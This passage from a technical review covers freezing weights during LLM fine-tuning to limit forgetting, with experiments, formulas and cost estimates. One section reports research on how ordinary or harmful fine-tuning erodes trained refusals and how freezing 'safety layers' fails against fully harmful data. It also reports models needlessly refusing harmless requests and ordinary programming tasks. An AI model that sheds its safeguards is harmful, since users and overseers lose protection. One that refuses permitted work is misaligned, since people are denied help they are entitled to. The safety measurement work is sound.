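The other explanation is that freezing helps the model keep abilities it had before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes weights that those abilities depend on, and freezing some of those weights may limit the damage. If so, a partly frozen model should stay closer to its starting score on tests such as MMLU, and freezing should help most where ordinary fine-tuning does the most harm. The choice of weights to freeze should also matter, because older abilities depend on some weights far more than on others.

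*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from and found that scores on general capabilities had fallen by an average of 33.2 percentage points. In one example, a model trained to estimate the nutritional content of meals gives a carbohydrate value for "Hello, world!". However, all 19 models specialise in mathematics, programming or nutrition, and training on varied conversation may do less harm.

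### What a weight change costs the old tasks

Let $L_{old}$ be the loss on the old tasks and $\Delta$ the change that fine-tuning makes to the starting weights $\theta_0$. For small changes,

$$L_{old}(\theta_0+\Delta)-L_{old}(\theta_0)\approx g^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

where $g$ is the slope of the old loss at the start and $H$ holds its curvatures. If pretraining has already brought this loss close to a minimum, the slope is near zero. If changes to different weights also do not interact, the cost is simply

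$$\tfrac12\sum_i h_i\,\Delta_i^2$$

where $h_i$ measures how sharply the old loss rises when weight $i$ moves alone.

In the earlier example, the sum of the two weights $a$ and $b$ must rise by 1 to fit the new data. Suppose their old-task curvatures are 1 and 9.

| Weights trained | Change in $a$ | Change in $b$ | Rise in old-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Only $a$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
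| Only $b$ | 0 | 1 | 4.5 |

All three runs fit the new data exactly. Compared with training both weights, freezing the sensitive weight $b$ cuts the damage by 60%, while freezing $a$ more than triples it. Freezing one at random causes an average damage of 2.5, twice as much as training both, because the remaining weight has to move twice as far and the damage grows with the square of the distance. Freezing the more sensitive weight reduces the damage only if its curvature is more than three times that of the other.

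ILA could not make this choice, because the two weights contribute equally to the new task and would get the same score.

### Frozen weights with changing inputs

Frozen weights can still behave differently after fine-tuning, because their inputs can change. In *What Should We Freeze?*, Leonel Aguilar tested how much this matters using a small image classifier in which he could cut individual connections. The network had learned to recognise everyday objects, and he then trained it to read digits with 70% of its units frozen. Accuracy on the objects fell to 5.6%, about chance, when trainable units could still feed into the frozen ones, but was 57.3% when he cut those connections. Accuracy on the digits was about 81% either way. Training every weight at a twentieth of the learning rate left object accuracy at 32.6%, so freezing most of the network without isolating it preserved less of the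 original skill than training the whole network slowly.

Isolation was not enough either, because cutting the connections into a randomly chosen 70% kept only 8.7%.

In a transformer, training some components can still change the inputs to frozen ones through the residual stream. Aguilar traced the sources of these changes for frozen feed-forward units in Qwen3-1.7B. About 49% of the change came from attention and 27% from feed-forward units that were still training. The remaining 24% came from other frozen units, whose outputs had changed because their own inputs had.

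### Guarded Freezing

Attention was the largest source of these changes, so Aguilar's method for transformers, Guarded Freezing, first freezes all the attention weights. It then freezes the individual feed-forward weights that would disturb the network most if they changed.

To estimate the disturbance, consider a matrix that computes $y=Wx$. Changing the weight $W_{ij}$ by $\delta$ changes output $i$ by $\delta x_j$, and the next part of the network multiplies that change by some gain $r_i$. If training moves all weights by similar amounts in unrelated directions, the expected squared disturbance is proportional to

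$$\pi_{ij}=r_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]$$

which Aguilar calls the drift-value. A weight whose input is typically 2 and whose gain is 3 scores 36, and one with an input of 0.5 and a gain of 1 scores 0.25. The drift-value stands in for the curvature $h_i$ in the estimate above. It needs only one forward pass over 12 short English prompts, without answers or gradients.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B learned 150 invented facts, such as the founder or year of something nonexistent, each phrased in four ways. Retention is the model's lowest score among HellaSwag and two sets of science questions, where guessing gives about 0.25. The table shows averages over nine runs.

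| Frozen weights | Retention | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.577 | |
| None | 0.263 | 0.988 |
| Attention | 0.356 | 0.990 |
| Attention and a random 35.2% of feed-forward weights | 0.426 | 0.994 |
| Attention and the top 35.2% by drift-value | 0.502 | 0.990 |
| Attention and the top 35.2% by Fisher score | 0.511 | 0.989 |

Guarded Freezing prevented about three quarters of the loss, and the model learned the facts equally well. Of the 0.239 gained, freezing attention accounts for 0.093, freezing a random part of the feed-forward weights for 0.070, and choosing that part by drift-value for another 0.076. Choosing by drift-value improved on random selection in all nine runs. Choosing by Fisher score worked as well, within the margin of error, but it requires gradients. On six models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, choosing by drift-value retained between 0.029 and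 0.152 more than random selection.

The score seems to need little information about the old tasks. Computing it from random tokens instead of English prompts gave nearly the same retention (0.503 against 0.500 in a matched pair of runs), and using the input size alone gave 0.492. The score may mainly identify inputs that are large regardless of the text.

Random freezing helped here, although it did harm in the two-weight example, where the remaining weight had to make up for the frozen one. Over 40 passes through a few hundred sentences at a constant learning rate, many weights probably move further than the facts require, and freezing them prevents that unnecessary movement. Aguilar's measurements fit this explanation. Let $L$ be the retention still lost after freezing attention. Freezing a random share $f$ of the feed-forward weights recovered roughly $fL$, as it would if each weight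 caused its own share of the loss and the others did not compensate for frozen weights. Choosing which weights to freeze by drift-value recovered about another third of $L$.

The rule also implies that freezing helps little when there is little forgetting. When $L$ was below 0.1, the advantage of drift-value over random selection was too small to pass Aguilar's threshold. This may be why the random controls on Llama 2-7B showed no benefit on MMLU. If LoRA had lowered that model's score by several points, freezing a random quarter of its matrices should have recovered some of them.

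### How much depends on the learning rate

Aguilar deliberately chose a harsh learning rate of 0.0001 to test retention, and with nothing frozen the model ended up scoring close to chance. In practice, anyone who saw that result would lower the rate. At half the rate, full fine-tuning had a retention of 0.405 and learned 99% of the facts, so halving the rate helped more than freezing attention did. Guarded Freezing still did better at the lower rate, where the reported gains add up to a retention of about 0.55. Aguilar did not search for the best rate for full fine-tuning, so this advantage could shrink further.

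Number formats can also freeze weights by accident. The 16-bit format bf16 stores so few digits that adding 0.0001 to a weight of 0.05 leaves it unchanged. Aguilar estimates that ordinary rounding would discard typical updates to 35.2% of this model's feed-forward weights at the main learning rate (the source of the figure in the table) and to 63.2% at half that rate. His main runs used stochastic rounding, which preserves small updates on average. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, switching the same freezing method to ordinary rounding raised retention from 0.524 to 0.625, close to the untuned 0.642, and the model learned as many facts. Comparisons of freezing methods can therefore mislead if the runs use different number formats.

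### New facts that displace old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about freezing in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (April 2026), a study of invented facts. They investigated why models that learn new facts start to get familiar ones wrong. After sorting questions by whether Qwen2.5-1.5B always or never answered them correctly, they trained it on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. They then tested it on other facts it had known before training. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

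| Training | Old facts, not trained on | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Feed-forward only | 78.2 | 94.1 |
| Gate and up matrices only | 88.3 | 24.2 |
| Down matrices only | 91.8 | 8.6 |
| Attention only | 93.1 | 1.0 |
| All weights, penalty on distance from an early copy | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| All weights, elastic weight consolidation | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4 | 94.8 |
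| All weights, self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |

Freezing preserved old facts only to the extent that it stopped the model from learning new ones. When Kaplan and colleagues trained on known facts alone, the model kept 95.8% of the old facts even with every weight trainable. They conclude that forgetting depends on how many new facts the model learns, regardless of which part of the network is trained. The relationship is not exact, since training only the query matrices taught the model almost nothing new but still left it slightly worse on old facts than training only the down matrices did.

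Freezing attention, which helped in Aguilar's experiment, made no difference here (78.2% against 78.0%). One likely reason is that Aguilar tested common sense and elementary science, whereas Kaplan and colleagues tested facts of the same kind as the new ones. To study the effect of this similarity, they taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. After a million facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the identifiers. With 10,000 facts and four degrees of resemblance, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, and they rose with the similarity measured before training.

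They explain this by treating the network's store of facts as a single matrix. Let $k$ be the vector that represents a place and $u$ the direction that favours a given answer. One training step on a new fact changes the output for an old place by

$$\Delta W\,k_{old}=\eta\,(u_{new}-\bar u)\,(k_{new}\cdot k_{old})$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ the average direction of the answers that the model currently expects. If the two places have similar vectors, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece.

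The two-weight example can show why freezing may not prevent this. Suppose the old fact also depends on the sum $a+b$, so that its loss rises by $\tfrac12k(a+b)^2$ for some constant $k$. Raising the sum by 1 then increases that loss by $k/2$, whichever weight moves. This is an extreme case, because similar names overlap only in part, which leaves room for other remedies. Kaplan and colleagues also froze whole types of matrix instead of selecting weights by sensitivity, as Guarded Freezing does, so a finer selection might have protected some of the old facts.

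Self-distillation was the remedy that worked best in their tests. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, kept a fixed copy, and then continued on all the facts with the loss

$$L=L_{new}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{copy}\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The second term (leaving out a temperature setting) penalises differences between the answer probabilities of the copy and those of the model in training. Applying it to only the 76 most likely tokens at each position worked just as well, but applying it to 76 random tokens did not help. The protection of old facts therefore seems to come from preserving the relative probabilities of plausible answers. The method needs extra memory and computation for the copy, and in this experiment it relied on knowing which facts the model had already learned.

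### Ordinary instruction data

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that better matches the usual purpose of SFT. They tested conversational ability with 200 AlpacaEval requests and factual accuracy with 229 questions.

| Training | Old facts, after training | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 82.0 | 38.8 |
| All weights | 79.5 | 50.5 |
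| Attention only | 86.0 | 47.2 |
| All weights, self-distillation | 85.2 | 52.3 |

Training only attention kept 15 more facts than training everything but scored 3.3 points lower in conversation. That gap is uncertain, because the same untuned model scored between 37.8 and 39.8 in repeated evaluations. It almost disappears if each run stops at its best point, since the attention-only run had reached 50.3 two passes earlier. Ordinary SFT answered 86.9% of the factual questions correctly after three passes, more than either remedy did at the end, but only 80.3% after the fourth. Stopping after the third pass might therefore have protected as many facts as freezing did.

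In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) fine-tuned three models of 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters on Alpaca with different parts frozen, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the kinds of text the models had learned earlier. Freezing the feed-forward networks reduced forgetting by 28 to 45%, but also reduced learning by 4 to 15%. Freezing attention reduced forgetting by 7 to 17% and learning by at most 1.5%. A shorter run with nothing frozen might have produced a similar tradeoff.

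The results changed when the data were in a language the models had seen little of. On a Korean version of Alpaca, freezing attention removed 16 to 43% of the forgetting with almost no loss of learning, while freezing the feed-forward networks reduced learning by 16 to 26%. In a separate experiment with plain Korean text, Han and colleagues traced 31 to 51% of the forgetting to rows of the output matrix, mostly those for tokens that rarely appear in the new data. Every training step slightly lowers the scores of absent tokens, and AdamW enlarges these small but consistent changes into full-sized updates. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, freezing the rows' least active weights removed 42.7% of the forgetting without reducing learning. Freezing random rows removed only 12.1% and reduced learning by 4.5%.

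### LoRA and elastic weight consolidation

LoRA is the most common alternative. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA's benefit depends on the subject. After instruction tuning on code, the score for older abilities was 0.509 with LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. After tuning on mathematics, the scores were 0.567 and 0.559. LoRA may forget less only because it learns less, as the title suggests, but Shuttleworth and colleagues found that it forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, although it could forget more at high learning rates.

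LoRA showed little advantage over full fine-tuning in a more recent comparison. In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with SFT. Full fine-tuning gained 15.3 points in mathematics and lost 12.7 on general tests. LoRA at rank 16 gained 9.6 and lost 12.1, so it lost more per point gained. Orthogonal fine-tuning, which rotates weight matrices instead of adding to them, had the best result, with a gain of 11.6 and a loss of 2.6. But doubling the size of its rotation blocks raised the loss to 11.0, so the result seems sensitive to block size. The general tests also used a context of only 1,024 tokens, so some models may have scored badly because their answers had become too long.

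In the same study, reinforcement learning that updated every weight raised the mathematics score by 12.3 points and the general score by 1.7. Training the whole network therefore does not necessarily cause forgetting.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) follows most directly from the estimate of old-task loss. It adds a penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

where the Fisher score $F_i$ stands in for the curvature. In the two-weight example, the least damaging way to raise the sum by 1 is to move $a$ by 0.9 and $b$ by 0.1, which costs 0.45. Freezing $b$ costs 0.5, so an ideal penalty does slightly better than an ideal freeze.

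Results with real networks are less encouraging. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, EWC kept 82.6% of the old facts. A stronger penalty raised this to 86.9% but reduced the share of new facts learned to 44.4%. They had to estimate the Fisher scores from known facts in the training set because the original pretraining data were unavailable. According to *MSSR* (2026), the difficulty of estimating importance across billions of weights is a general obstacle to such methods. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies a similar penalty only to the LoRA weights, which are far fewer, and reports about 4 points less forgetting than ordinary LoRA. Stronger penalties again slowed or reduced learning.

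### Replay and learning rates

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. *MSSR* describes it as especially practical because it requires no estimate of which weights matter. The original data are rarely available for a pretrained model, but a substitute may be enough. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that approximate replay cut forgetting to about a third of the level under standard LoRA training, with no loss of learning. Adding a light penalty cut forgetting to less than a seventh of that level.

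Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, change only the size of the training steps. They prove that the damage in one step of gradient descent is at most roughly proportional to $\eta\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the current training loss. Their schedule, FINCH, holds this quantity steady by setting

$$\eta=\frac{\eta_{base}}{\sqrt{L}}$$

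up to a fixed maximum. When the loss is 4, the rate is half of $\eta_{base}$, and when the loss has fallen to 0.25, the rate is twice $\eta_{base}$. The model therefore takes small steps while the new material is still unfamiliar.

Two models were trained on facts about fictional authors. The table gives their accuracy on those facts and the average change in their scores on four general tests. Before training, accuracy on the facts was about 53%.

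| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, general change | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, general change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Fixed low learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| Penalty on distance from the start | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

FINCH almost eliminated the forgetting with no loss of learning. The theorem does not fully explain why, because it assumes plain gradient descent, in which a higher loss can produce larger steps. The experiments used AdamW, which largely removes that link between loss and step size. The measured result still seriously challenges the case for freezing, because it suggests that much of the damage comes from taking large steps at the wrong time.

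Tang and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the original model unchanged. The fine-tuned model generates an answer, then the original model receives it and writes the final one. This preserved 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the lost general performance on average. However, every request requires two models and two answers.

### Comparisons at equal learning

Comparisons are fairest between models that have learned the new task equally well. Freezing has beaten full fine-tuning in such comparisons, most clearly in Aguilar's experiments. Layer-selective LoRA's better retention in mathematics also fits the forgetting explanation, as does the smaller rise in perplexity after tuning only middle blocks.

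The comparisons with LoRA favour freezing, but the result can depend on the rounding method. When both methods used the same number format and learned similar amounts, Guarded Freezing retained 0.064 more than LoRA on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.053 more on Qwen2.5-1.5B. However, LoRA with ordinary rounding retained 0.047 more than Guarded Freezing with stochastic rounding on Qwen2.5-1.5B. On SmolLM2-1.7B, freezing retained 0.046 more than LoRA but learned 9.6 percentage points fewer facts, so that comparison is inconclusive.

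Freezing does not clearly outperform the other remedies. Self-distillation kept nearly as many facts as attention-only training on Alpaca and scored higher on conversation. Replay did better than freezing in the Half Fine-Tuning tests. None of these studies compares Guarded Freezing with FINCH, although both were used to teach models invented facts and both have reported results for Qwen3-4B. Running the two methods on the same facts and general tests would show whether choosing which weights to train still helps once the learning rate is well chosen.

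## What freezing does to trained refusals

Fine-tuning can also weaken trained refusals, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. This mainly concerns people who fine-tune a finished assistant, since a base model has few refusals to lose. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 ordinary questions and answers about finance and general topics. The model complied with 5.8% of 520 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 44.4% afterwards. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes similar losses after training on specialised data.

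When Li and colleagues repeated the training with seven blocks frozen, the model complied with only 9.6% of the harmful requests. Its AlpacaEval 2.0 score was 25.4, against 25.6 for the fully fine-tuned model. They ran the same comparison on four assistants, and the two versions never differed by more than 0.5 points on AlpacaEval, so conversational quality gave no reason to choose the safer one.

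### Finding the blocks to freeze

The study, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, looks for a contiguous range of blocks on which refusals depend most. Li and colleagues put 100 harmless and 100 harmful questions into the same template. The template always ends with the same token, so the vector at the last position is identical for every question when it enters the first block. It then changes as attention brings in information from the question. For each block $l$, they measured

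$$\mathrm{gap}(l)=\mathrm{avg}\big[\angle(n_l,m_l)-\angle(n_l,n'_l)\big]$$

where $n_l$ and $n'_l$ are the block's output vectors for two harmless questions and $m_l$ is its output for a harmful one. If harmless questions are 20 degrees apart on average and a harmless and a harmful question are 30 degrees apart, the gap is 10 degrees. In all four assistants, the gap was close to zero in the first blocks, widened in the middle of the network and then levelled off. The stretch where it widens gives a first estimate of the range.

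To refine the estimate, they multiplied the weights in the range by a constant and counted how many of 721 harmless questions with alarming verbs, such as "how to kill the process", the model refused. Llama-2-7b-chat refused 169 before scaling. Multiplying the weights in blocks 9 to 12 by 1.15 raised the count to 187. Extending the range to block 14 raised it to 237, but including block 15 lowered it to 218, so they ended the range at 14. They then extended the range to earlier blocks, and the count peaked at 297 with blocks 6 to 14 and fell to 189 when they added block 5. The method selected blocks 6 to 14 for this model (counting from 0), 6 to 12 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 11 for gemma-2b-it and 11 to 15 for Phi-3-mini. The range for Llama 2 largely matches the blocks that Liu and colleagues' CKA ranking selected without using harmful prompts.

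The exact boundaries are somewhat uncertain. Li and colleagues attribute the drop at block 5 to dilution by a block that has little to do with refusals. But scaling an irrelevant block should leave the count roughly unchanged, and scaling block 5 removed 108 refusals. It may instead have disturbed the input to the blocks above it. However, shrinking and enlarging Phi-3-mini's weights led to the same range, so the result does not depend entirely on one scaling factor.

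They also found no gap in the base versions of three of the models and concluded that safety training creates these layers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that base models already distinguish harmful from harmless requests. A simple classifier using a base model's activations ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 91 to 94% of the time, compared with 95 to 98% for the safety-trained versions. Safety training therefore seems to strengthen an existing distinction and connect it to refusals, and an average angle can miss the weaker distinction in base models.

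### What freezing protected

Li and colleagues trained all the blocks outside the selected range. As controls, they froze all the blocks before the range or all those after it. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with after training on the ordinary data.

| Model | Before training | Nothing frozen | Selected range frozen | Earlier blocks frozen | Later blocks frozen |
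|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.8 | 44.4 | 9.6 | 59.4 | 37.3 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 1.4 | 10.6 | 2.9 | 33.7 | 13.7 |
| gemma-2b-it | 3.3 | 18.3 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.8 | 40.0 | 7.1 | 34.0 | 35.1 |

Full fine-tuning raised the rate by 25.5 points on average, and freezing the selected range reduced the rise to 3.5. Gemma provides the cleanest control because its 18 blocks divide into three groups of six. Only freezing the middle group helped. On Llama 3, freezing the last 19 blocks protected refusals far less than freezing the selected seven, so the benefit does not come simply from training fewer weights.

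Freezing the wrong blocks can weaken refusals. After fine-tuning with its first six blocks frozen, Llama 2 complied with about three times as many harmful requests as it did after full fine-tuning. This may be because the remaining blocks, including those in the selected range, had to change more to fit the new data.

The frozen models did about as well on the new task as the fully fine-tuned ones. On Rouge-L, which measures word sequences shared with reference answers, they scored slightly higher in three cases and lower for Llama 2 (0.248 against 0.270). MMLU scores differed by at most 1.2 points. But there are no Rouge-L scores for the untuned models, so it is unclear how much either version had learned.

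The learning rates, from 0.0001 to 0.0006, were also high for full fine-tuning. Aguilar used the lowest of these in his retention tests as a deliberately harsh setting. A lower rate might have preserved many of the refusals without freezing any layers, but Li and colleagues do not report such a run on the ordinary data.

Freezing scattered weights did little to preserve refusals. Li and colleagues froze the same share of the network as before, but chose individual weights that earlier research had identified as critical for safety. Llama 3 then complied with 43.7% of the harmful requests, almost the same as with nothing frozen. This may be partly because the inputs to those weights changed, a problem Aguilar also found. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes fine-tuning as shifting and distorting the internal representations behind refusals, and reports that preserving those representations directly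 gives better protection.

Another experiment suggests that refusals are spread more widely across the network than the term "safety layers" implies. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into the models they came from. They searched for the most useful group of four blocks in two pairs of models on three test sets, and all six searches picked the feed-forward matrices of blocks 8 to 11. They then used a larger set of 100 harmful requests that one safety-trained model refused and its original answered. Copying that group produced only 13 refusals, while copying the feed-forward matrices of every block produced 61 and copying all the attention matrices produced 8. Copying every matrix in the second half of the network produced 44 refusals, compared with 24 for the first half, even though blocks 8 to 11 are in the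 first half.

### When the training data contain harmful examples

Freezing protects refusals less as harmful examples make up more of the training data. When Li and colleagues added 50 harmful examples to 1,000 ordinary ones, Llama 2 complied with 7.9% of harmful requests with the selected range of layers frozen and 26.0% with nothing frozen. With 200 harmful examples, the figures were 68.3% and 93.5%.

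Lee and colleagues froze the published ranges of blocks in the same four models, but trained them on entirely harmful data. Refusal rates fell from over 92% to between 0 and 19%, and the published range did not do clearly better on any model than the same number of blocks frozen elsewhere. Someone who intends to remove a model's refusals can therefore do so despite the freeze. This does not contradict the earlier result on ordinary data, which no independent group appears to have repeated.

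They also used a different method to locate a larger range, the first 18 of the 32 blocks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and froze it. Training on harmful data had a similar outcome because it did the damage in the blocks that could still change. Finding where a model performs a function again did not show how to protect it, as Hase and colleagues found with stored facts.

The same freeze can help when a few harmful examples enter the training data by mistake. When 5% of a mixed training set was harmful, the model learned its new task and still refused 74 to 92% of harmful requests. At 15%, it refused only 8 to 14%, so the data still need to be checked.

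### Adding refusals to a reasoning model

Safety training can also come last. Developers of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, often find that training for reasoning has weakened refusals. SFT on harmful requests paired with refusals can restore the refusals, but it tends to lower reasoning scores.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that LoRA made the answers of three reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while keeping their reasoning close to its original level. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and a rank of 1 was enough on the 14B model.

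They then trained only the up matrices in 16 of that model's 48 blocks, comparing blocks 5–20, 17–32 and 25–40. For each range, they saved the model after each of ten passes and plotted safety against scores in mathematics, science and programming. Training blocks 17–32 gave the best balance. In mathematics and science it matched training the up matrices in all 48 blocks, and in programming it scored slightly lower.

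This is modest evidence about depth. It comes from one model, the results appear only as plots, and the mathematics test has 30 problems. The ranges also overlap, since half of the blocks in the middle range are also in the late range.

The theory in the same paper concerns LoRA's rank. It considers a single linear map and assumes that the old and new tasks depend on unrelated input directions. If the new task needs an update of rank $r_{new}$ and LoRA has rank $r\ge r_{new}$, then, apart from a negligible term and under some conditions on noise,

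$$L_{old}\le C\,\frac{r-r_{new}}{d_{old}}$$

Here $C$ is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, and $d_{old}$ measures how many directions the old ability is spread across. With four ranks more than necessary, the bound is 4% of $C$ if $d_{old}=100$, but $2C$ if $d_{old}=2$, which is too loose to be useful. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that reasoning has a large $d_{old}$ and that refusals need only a small rank. As they expected, LoRA did not give a good balance on a 1.5B model without reasoning training, but that model also differed in size. The theory does not address which blocks to train.

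### Why the two ranges need not match

Li and colleagues started with models that already refused and trained them on data that did not teach refusals, so they needed to freeze the blocks where changes would most damage refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used refusals to train models that refused too little, so they needed blocks where a small change would add refusal without harming reasoning. In the terms used earlier, refusal is an old ability in the first case and the new data in the second.

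Suppose one block detects that a request is harmful and a later block turns that signal into a refusal. If ordinary fine-tuning would damage the detector, freezing it preserves the refusals. If the detector already works but the later block doesn't use its signal, training the later block is enough to add refusals. Lee and colleagues found that base models already separate harmful from harmless prompts, which makes the second case plausible.

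The published layer ranges overlap only partly. Li and colleagues froze layers at relative depths of about 0.2 to 0.4 in Llama 3, while Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained layers at about 0.33 to 0.67. The models also differ, so the mismatch does not count against either result. But it means that a range found for adding refusals needs to be tested separately before anyone freezes it to preserve them.

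### Measuring refusals

Anyone who fine-tunes an assistant should measure how often it refuses harmful requests, gives unsafe answers, and needlessly refuses harmless requests, using the same prompts and settings before and after training. They should report these results alongside a score on the new task.

Refusals and unsafe answers should be counted separately because a reply can be safe without being a refusal. When asked to teach people cyberbullying, one of Lee and colleagues' models replied that it is best to be respectful and kind. Lee and colleagues checked 91,090 replies both for refusal phrases and with Llama-Guard, a model that labels replies as safe or unsafe. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 replies, and Llama-Guard labelled 92% of these safe although they contained no refusal phrase. When the training data were entirely harmful, freezing the lower blocks raised the share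 of safe replies without a refusal phrase from 7% to 30%, while explicit refusals stayed near zero.

Tests of refusal should also measure needless refusals, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests. One attempted repair in Lee and colleagues' tests brought refusals back to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of harmless prompts. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that their fully fine-tuned models often refused ordinary programming tasks, so part of the apparent loss of reasoning may have been needless refusal. In Zong and colleagues' experiment, copying all the feed-forward matrices also brought back 33 of 100 needless refusals that the safety-trained model had made. Li and colleagues chose their blocks by how strongly the blocks affected needless refusals, so freezing them may preserve needless refusals too, but the comparisons of their fine-tuned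 models do not include such refusals. Tests should use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as those in XSTest and OR-Bench, along with a sample of ordinary requests from the intended users.

The number of prompts limits how small a drop in refusal rate the test can detect. Suppose the rate falls from 95% to 90%. With 100 prompts, treating the two measurements as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. With 520 prompts, the standard error is about 1.6 points, and the same drop is roughly three standard errors.

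## Running the training and checking the result

A partly frozen training takes eight steps, from choosing what to freeze to accepting or rejecting the result.

1. Decide what the freezing is for. It may be meant to save memory, save time or keep old abilities, and these aims favour different choices.
2. Choose the unit and the share. A quarter of the matrices, spread through the network, is the mildest option with evidence behind it. Keep a list of the frozen matrices and note what share of the weights they hold.
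3. Write down the largest acceptable loss on each test.
4. Estimate memory and step time, and compare them with those of LoRA.
5. Train for ten steps and confirm that only the intended weights have moved.
6. Search for the best learning rate separately for each method, using held-out examples and not the final tests.
7. Train the frozen model and the comparison models, repeating the main ones with several random seeds.
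8. Score all of them with the same prompts and settings, including refusal tests if the starting model was an assistant, and apply the limits from step 3.

### Memory

In a common setup for Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, each trainable weight takes 16 bytes. The weight itself and its gradient take 2 bytes each in a 16-bit format. A more exact 32-bit copy of the weight takes 4, and so does each of two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square. A frozen weight needs only its own 2 bytes. With $N$ billion weights and a share $f$ frozen, the total in gigabytes is

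$$N\,(16-14f)$$

The table applies this to 7 billion weights. It also gives the computation per step, explained below, as a percentage of full fine-tuning.

| Share frozen | Memory | Computation, frozen weights scattered | Computation, frozen weights at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 112 GB | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 87.5 GB | 92% | 83% |
| 50% | 63 GB | 83% | 67% |
| 70% | 43.4 GB | 77% | 53% |

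These totals exclude activations, the intermediate values that the forward pass stores for the backward pass. Activations grow with the batch size and the length of the text. In *MISA*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured 150.5 GB for full fine-tuning of Llama 3-8B. The formula gives 128 GB for 8 billion weights, which leaves about 22 GB for activations and other overhead.

Other setups store less. *LISA* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured 59 GB for Llama 2-7B, which would fit a setup that keeps everything in 16-bit formats and uses 8 bytes per weight. Freezing a weight then saves 6 bytes instead of 14. Shi and colleagues measured about 85 GB for full fine-tuning and 35 GB with 70% of the matrices frozen, a saving of 59%, which is close to the 61% in the table.

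Someone who only wants to save memory should probably use LoRA. For Llama 2-7B, the fixed weights take 14 GB, and rank-32 additions to every matrix take little more than 1 GB, including the optimiser. Freezing some of those additions saves much less because they are already small. Shi and colleagues report a 13% saving with 70% of the matrices frozen in their revised paper, down from 22% in the first version.

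### Computation

Matrix multiplications take most of the time in a training step. The backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass because each matrix needs two multiplications, one to carry the error signal back and one to compute the weight gradients. Weight gradients therefore take about a third of the step. A frozen matrix doesn't need them, but the error signal still has to pass through it to reach trainable matrices earlier in the model. Freezing a share $f$ of the matrices, scattered through the model, saves about $f/3$ of the step, or about 8% when a quarter are frozen.

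If all the frozen weights are at the bottom of the network, the backward pass can stop when it reaches them, and the saving doubles to $2f/3$, so freezing the bottom half saves a third. The embeddings have to be frozen too, because otherwise the backward pass must run through every layer to reach them.

Measured times agree fairly well with this count. LoRA computes almost no gradients for the original weights, so it should need about two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines report about 67%. Freezing 70% of the matrices should save 23% under the rule, which matches Shi and colleagues' step times. Half Fine-Tuning saved 31.5%, nearly twice the 17% the rule predicts for freezing half the matrices, scattered through the model. The optimiser also has fewer weights to update, which may account for the extra saving.

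Freezing the bottom half of the layers is the fastest arrangement but not the best for quality, since models trained only near the output did poorly in several of the depth experiments. Freezing the bottom quarter is a safer compromise. It saves about 17% of the computation and did little harm to Llama 2-7B in the LoRA controls.

### Changing the frozen blocks during training

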